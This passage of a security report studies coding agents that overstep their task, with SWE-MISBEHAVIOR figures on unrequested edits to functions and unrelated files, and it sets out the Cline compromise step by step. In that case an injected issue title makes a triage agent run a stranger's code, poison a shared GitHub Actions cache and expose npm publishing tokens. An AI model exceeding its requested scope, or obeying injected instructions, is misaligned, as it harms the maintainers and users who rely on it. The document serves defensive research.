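In another set of 17 scenarios, agents broke the contract in 82% of runs under a general allowlist that wasn't fitted to the task, and in none under PORTICO. The same contract decided what PORTICO blocked and what counted as a violation, so the zero is less impressive than it seems. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, the agent completed every task without a violation under every scheme, including unrestricted access, so permission limits may make no visible difference in ordinary work.

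### Unrequested changes inside permitted files

A mistaken agent can also make a bad edit in a file that it is supposed to change. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, measured how often coding agents do more than the user asked when there is no attacker. One group of tasks had agents delete files or move functions from one file to another. The table separates unrequested changes to the function itself from edits to unrelated files:

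| Agent and model | Changed the function's content | Edited unrelated files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 8.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 38.0% | 2.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 12.5% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.0% | 21.5% |

A path allowlist that named only the files involved in the move should stop the edits to unrelated files. It would still allow all the changes to the function, because the agent can't move the function without editing the files that contain it. For three of these four agents, the changes the allowlist would miss were more common than those it would stop, and for OpenHands with GPT-5 they were 19 times as common.

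These percentages don't measure how much harm the changes did. An altered comment inside the function counts the same as an altered calculation. All four models are at least a year old. But the comparison shows why a path check needs something that examines content, such as a reviewer or a test that compares the function before and after the move. A harness could also offer the agent a tool that moves a function without rewriting it. Do and colleagues built tools of this kind and had another model choose which tools and guidelines the agent received for each task. With this setup, the average rate of misbehaviour fell by 52% for one agent and 32% for another. Written rules in the prompt hardly changed the average. Some unrequested edits continued because the agents could still use their general editor and the shell.

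### Finding permissions that a task doesn't need

CapScope's ceiling is only as good as the model's prediction. The prediction was too narrow in two of the failed repairs, and at least some of the successful attacks used permissions that were too broad. Rashidi finds that research on limiting agents generally assumes a competent and honest policy author and doesn't address mistakes in the policy.

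One way to find excess permissions is to remove them and see whether the task still works. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, apply this to coding rule files. A language model lists the permissions that a rule file asks for. The system then runs the task with all of them and again with each one removed in turn. Let $P$ be the full set of permissions, and let $T(Q) = 1$ if the agent's work passes the project's tests when it has only the permissions in $Q$. A permission $p$ is unnecessary for the task if

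$$T(P) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(P \setminus \{p\}) = 1.$$

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rules from the AIShellJack study and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a rule file took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

Shi and colleagues tested rule files, but the same method could tighten a path allowlist. For the login repair, an operator could remove `src/auth/keys.py` from the writable files and run the repair again. If the tests still passed, the agent never needed to edit the key. This would be wasteful for a one-time repair, which is finished before the operator knows the answer, but it suits a recurring job, such as a weekly update of the same configuration files. The method can't help when the task involves the sensitive file. If the developer asks the agent to replace the signing key, the agent needs permission to edit it, and someone has to check where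 the new key came from.

### Separate permissions in existing agents

Developers can already set up part of this arrangement by hand. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, lets them set general permission rules and add rules for each agent. Its documentation includes an example of a reviewer that can't edit any file. OpenCode can also limit edits to a path pattern, such as the `.mdx` files in one documentation directory. A team could combine the two so that the agent running the tests can't write files and the agent editing the documentation can change only those pages.

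Anthropic's agent software for Claude lets developers choose the tools for each sub-agent. They can withhold the edit tool from a test runner, for example, but a tool list alone doesn't limit which files an agent with the edit tool may change. If they omit the list, the sub-agent inherits every tool available to sub-agents. A team that splits work among several agents but keeps this default gets little of CapScope's protection.

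Handwritten rules stay the same across tasks, so they tend to be broader than a list made for a single repair. Making a list for every task means dealing with more refusals. In *Coding agent harnesses with my-pi*, Spence describes a personal tool that can, for example, limit an agent's edits to five files. It has blocked agents 133 times across 69 sessions since late June. The count doesn't separate stray edits from necessary ones, and someone has to do that before deciding whether to widen the list.

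## Cline: a release compromised through a later job

On 17 February 2026, an intruder used Cline's publishing token to release an unauthorised version of its command-line coding agent on npm, a public package registry. The most likely route to the token began with an AI agent that sorted incoming issues, although the job that ran this agent never held the token.

According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), the intruder changed the version number and added an installation script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer. All other files matched the previous release, and Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

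The bad version appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Cline published a clean one at 11:23 a.m., so anyone who installed the latest version during the nearly eight hours in between got OpenClaw too. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads, but these may include automated builds and repeat installations, so fewer people may have been affected.

Rizwan writes that OpenClaw posed no security risk, but Likhith calls it a persistent backdoor because its background service can run commands and read credentials. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, a security company, who rated the impact as low because the installation didn't start that service. If Plate is right, the danger Likhith describes arose only where someone later started OpenClaw. But the intruder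 could have used the same token to publish malware.

### What Khan demonstrated and what the intruder did

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline privately on 1 January and published it on 9 February, after several messages went unanswered. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that he tested only the first step of the attack, in his own copy of the repository and with his own model key. Claude Opus 4.5 followed an instruction in an issue title every time and ran code that Khan had chosen. In the GitInject tests, the newer Opus 4.7 resisted every instruction in issue text. Khan worked out the remaining steps from Cline's workflow files and his earlier research on caches, and he didn't take Cline's tokens.

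The evidence about the intruder is less complete:

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue agent | Cline confirms it |
| 28 January 2026 | An unknown account opens an issue containing an injected instruction | Michael Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way | Khan saw the failures and took them as signs of a tampered cache |
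| 9 February | Cline removes the agent and tries to replace its publishing tokens, but deletes the wrong npm token | Cline confirms it |
| 10 February | Someone claims in an anonymous email to have working Cline credentials | Khan reports receiving it |
| 17 February | The intruder publishes the bad version with the remaining token | Cline confirms it |

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes with high confidence that the account that opened the January issue belonged to the intruder. The issue closely copied an injection from Khan's test repository, which had been public. But the links from that issue to the stolen token, and from the theft to the publication, rest on timing and similar techniques. Bargury also dates the theft to the minute the issue was opened, which can't be right if the intruder used Khan's route, because that route depended on a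 later nightly release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* is more cautious and says an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the issue agent and the cache.

The motive is also uncertain. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because OpenClaw isn't malware and the same account had just attacked a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters.

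### From the issue agent to the release job

The route that Khan described has five steps:

1. A stranger opens an issue. Cline let any GitHub user start the agent this way, and the workflow put the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions.
2. An injected instruction in the title makes the agent run the stranger's code on the runner.
3. That code puts altered files in a cache that the repository's workflows share.
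4. The nightly release job restores those files and runs them.
5. The altered code reads the publishing tokens, which the release job needs.

A cache keeps files, such as packages, that jobs would otherwise download again. In GitHub Actions, every workflow on the main branch can write to the same cache, including workflows that don't use caching themselves.

A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but an attacker can get GitHub to delete the entry and then store altered files under the same name. GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when the cache exceeds its size limit, so the attacker fills it with junk until the legitimate entries are gone. According to Khan, this became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began deleting entries immediately instead of once a day.

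The agent's job seemed well restricted. Its GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't push code. The only other credential in the job was the model key, so anyone who reviewed this job alone would have found no publishing token to remove.

To find every credential the agent might reach, a reviewer has to follow what each job passes on. Let $C_j$ be the credentials in job $j$. Let $R(a)$ contain the agent's job $a$ and every job that runs files written by a job already in the set. The credentials within reach are then

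$$C_{\text{reach}}(a) = \bigcup_{j \in R(a)} C_j.$$

The shared cache put the nightly release job in $R(a)$, which brought in that job's tokens for npm and two editor extension marketplaces. Token stripping had worked for the agent's job but not for all of $R(a)$.

A path allowlist on the agent's commits wouldn't have helped, because the attack didn't need to change a file in the repository. Khan recommends denying an issue agent the shell and the tools that write files, which would have blocked the second step. Cline removed its issue agent entirely and stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials. Removing the caches protects more broadly, because it also covers other jobs that a stranger might hijack, but it makes each release a few minutes slower.

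### A nightly token that could publish to everyone

Cline had protected its production releases more carefully. The production workflow didn't use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each release. The nightly workflow published test versions, but its tokens could also publish production versions. An npm token of this kind covers a whole package, and Cline used the same package for test and production versions. The two extension marketplaces tie tokens to the publisher, and Cline also used the same publisher for both kinds of release.

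A thief could therefore skip the approval step by stealing the nightly token and publishing from another computer. Khan recommends giving nightly versions their own package and publisher, so that nobody can use their tokens to publish to ordinary users. This separation could have protected many people, because Cline had announced five million installs. Cline audited its releases on every channel and found no other unauthorised versions.

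The npm token still worked for eight days after Cline thought it had revoked it. The team had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because the exposed one didn't appear there. Cline now tests whether an old credential still works, a check that would have revealed the mistake on 9 February.

Cline also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. GitHub Actions now proves the workflow's identity to npm for each release, and the package carries a signed record of its origin. According to Likhith, earlier releases already had such records, but the bad version lacked one, which helped StepSecurity, a security company, flag it within 14 minutes. The old token had remained as a second way to publish. Plate advises maintainers to turn off publishing with ordinary tokens when they adopt the new method.

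This change prevents a thief from publishing weeks later with a stolen token. It doesn't stop altered code inside the release job from publishing during the run, and the package would then have a genuine record of its origin. So Cline still needs to keep untrusted caches out of that job.

### Two patterns in other workflows

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, searched for similar weaknesses across GitHub. They define agentic workflow injection as a flaw that lets a stranger's text influence an agent, or the steps after it, with the workflow's permissions. It has two patterns:

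- In prompt-to-agent injection, the text reaches an agent that has tools, and the agent does what the attacker wants. Cline's issue agent had this flaw.
- In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences what a model writes, and a later script uses that output to change something. The model needs no tools of its own.

The researchers first examined 1,033 actions listed or described as AI-assisted. They classified 160 as agents and 572 as simpler uses of a language model, while the other 301 didn't use one. Only 21 had a setting to control who could start the model. One of these was Anthropic's action, which Cline used, but Cline had set it to let anyone start the model.

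They then built a program called TaintAWI, which reads workflow files without running them:

1. It marks text that strangers can control, such as issue titles, as tainted.
2. It follows that text through variables, scripts and jobs.
3. If tainted text enters a model's prompt, it marks everything the model writes in response as tainted too.
4. It reports a flaw if tainted text reaches an agent with tools, or if tainted model output reaches a script that can change something.
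5. It drops the report if an effective access rule keeps outsiders from starting the workflow. An instruction telling the model to ignore injections doesn't count.

TaintAWI flagged 519 of 13,392 workflows. The researchers reviewed each one by hand and judged 496 exploitable. Of these, 103 had the prompt-to-agent pattern and 419 had the prompt-to-script pattern, including 26 with both. The researchers say 343 of the flaws were previously unknown.

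Without the third step, the program found only the 103 prompt-to-agent cases. Maintainers who respond to an incident like Cline's by taking away the model's tools prevent the first pattern, but a script that uses the model's answer without checking it can still do the damage.

### What the counts leave out

The researchers reviewed workflow files and don't report live attacks on all 496 workflows. In some, the model might recognise the injection and refuse. The possible harm ranges from a wrong label on an issue to commands executed on the runner.

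The total also counts many related flaws separately. GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, appears in 393 of the 496 cases. Of the 519 flagged workflows, 93 had copied an outdated version of the same GitHub template. This makes some of the mistakes easy to fix in bulk, but GitHub's correction to the template didn't update the copies.

Wang and colleagues can't say how many flaws they missed. When they checked 400 warnings that only other scanners had raised, they found 13 real flaws that TaintAWI had missed. They also excluded cache poisoning from the study. TaintAWI should be able to flag an issue agent like Cline's, but it wouldn't trace the attack through the cache to the release job.

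Fixes came slowly. The researchers gave priority to 187 of the new cases, but 102 of the repositories had no private way to report a vulnerability. When they wrote the paper, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases.

### An unsafe handover and its repair

The outdated GitHub template shows how a seemingly harmless job can run unintended commands. It asked a model to summarise each new issue, then posted the summary as a comment. The workflow pasted the summary into a shell script before the shell read the script. Certain punctuation in the summary could end the quoted text early, and the shell would run the rest as a command in a script that had a token with write access to issues.

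In February 2026, GitHub changed the template to put the summary in a variable. The shell now reads the command first and inserts the summary only as text. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in the same way. An attacker may still be able to influence what the comment says, but can't use punctuation in the summary to run a command.

A later job may need to validate the model's output even if it handles that output only as text. In an example workflow from Google, the model chose labels for a batch of issues and returned each issue's number. The next job checked the labels but not whether the number belonged to the batch, so an injected instruction could relabel a different issue. The job needed to compare each number with the list sent to the model. Google fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

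### What the trusted step has to distrust

TaintAWI's third step leads to a rule for staged commits. If an agent has read a stranger's text, everything its job could have written is untrusted data. The trusted step may check, store or display that data, but must not run it or use it to decide what the step's credentials act on.

The rule covers names as well as file contents. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* describes an automated campaign against GitHub workflows that hid its attacks in places such as a branch name, a file name and a modified script. The attackers used tokens stolen by the bot to push commits and delete releases.

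Here are an unsafe and a safe version of the documentation agent's handover:

| What the agent's job supplies | Unsafe trusted step | Safe trusted step |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Applies it and builds the website while holding the write token | Checks the size and paths, applies it and runs nothing from it |
| File names | Pastes them into a shell script | Treats each name as a single value and refuses any that isn't on the allowlist |
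| Branch name | Uses the agent's choice in a command | Creates its own name |
| Cached packages | Restores them from a shared cache | Uses no cache that the agent's job could write |
| Commit message and summary | Pastes them into a shell script | Limits their length and passes them on as text |
| Issue number | Posts wherever the agent asks | Uses the issue that started the run |

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies several of these rules, including the path checks and the restriction on where comments go. A maintainer who writes a custom workflow has to add them all. The trusted step should also load its scripts from the main branch, because the agent's patch could otherwise replace the checks.

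As another precaution, Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and having it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainers' instructions, but the agent still reads them, so its output needs the same checks.

If the maintainers test the website build in a separate job without credentials, that job also mustn't be able to write to a cache that the trusted step uses. If the agent can change the build script, it can make a broken build report success, so the result can help a reviewer but shouldn't be enough to merge the change automatically.
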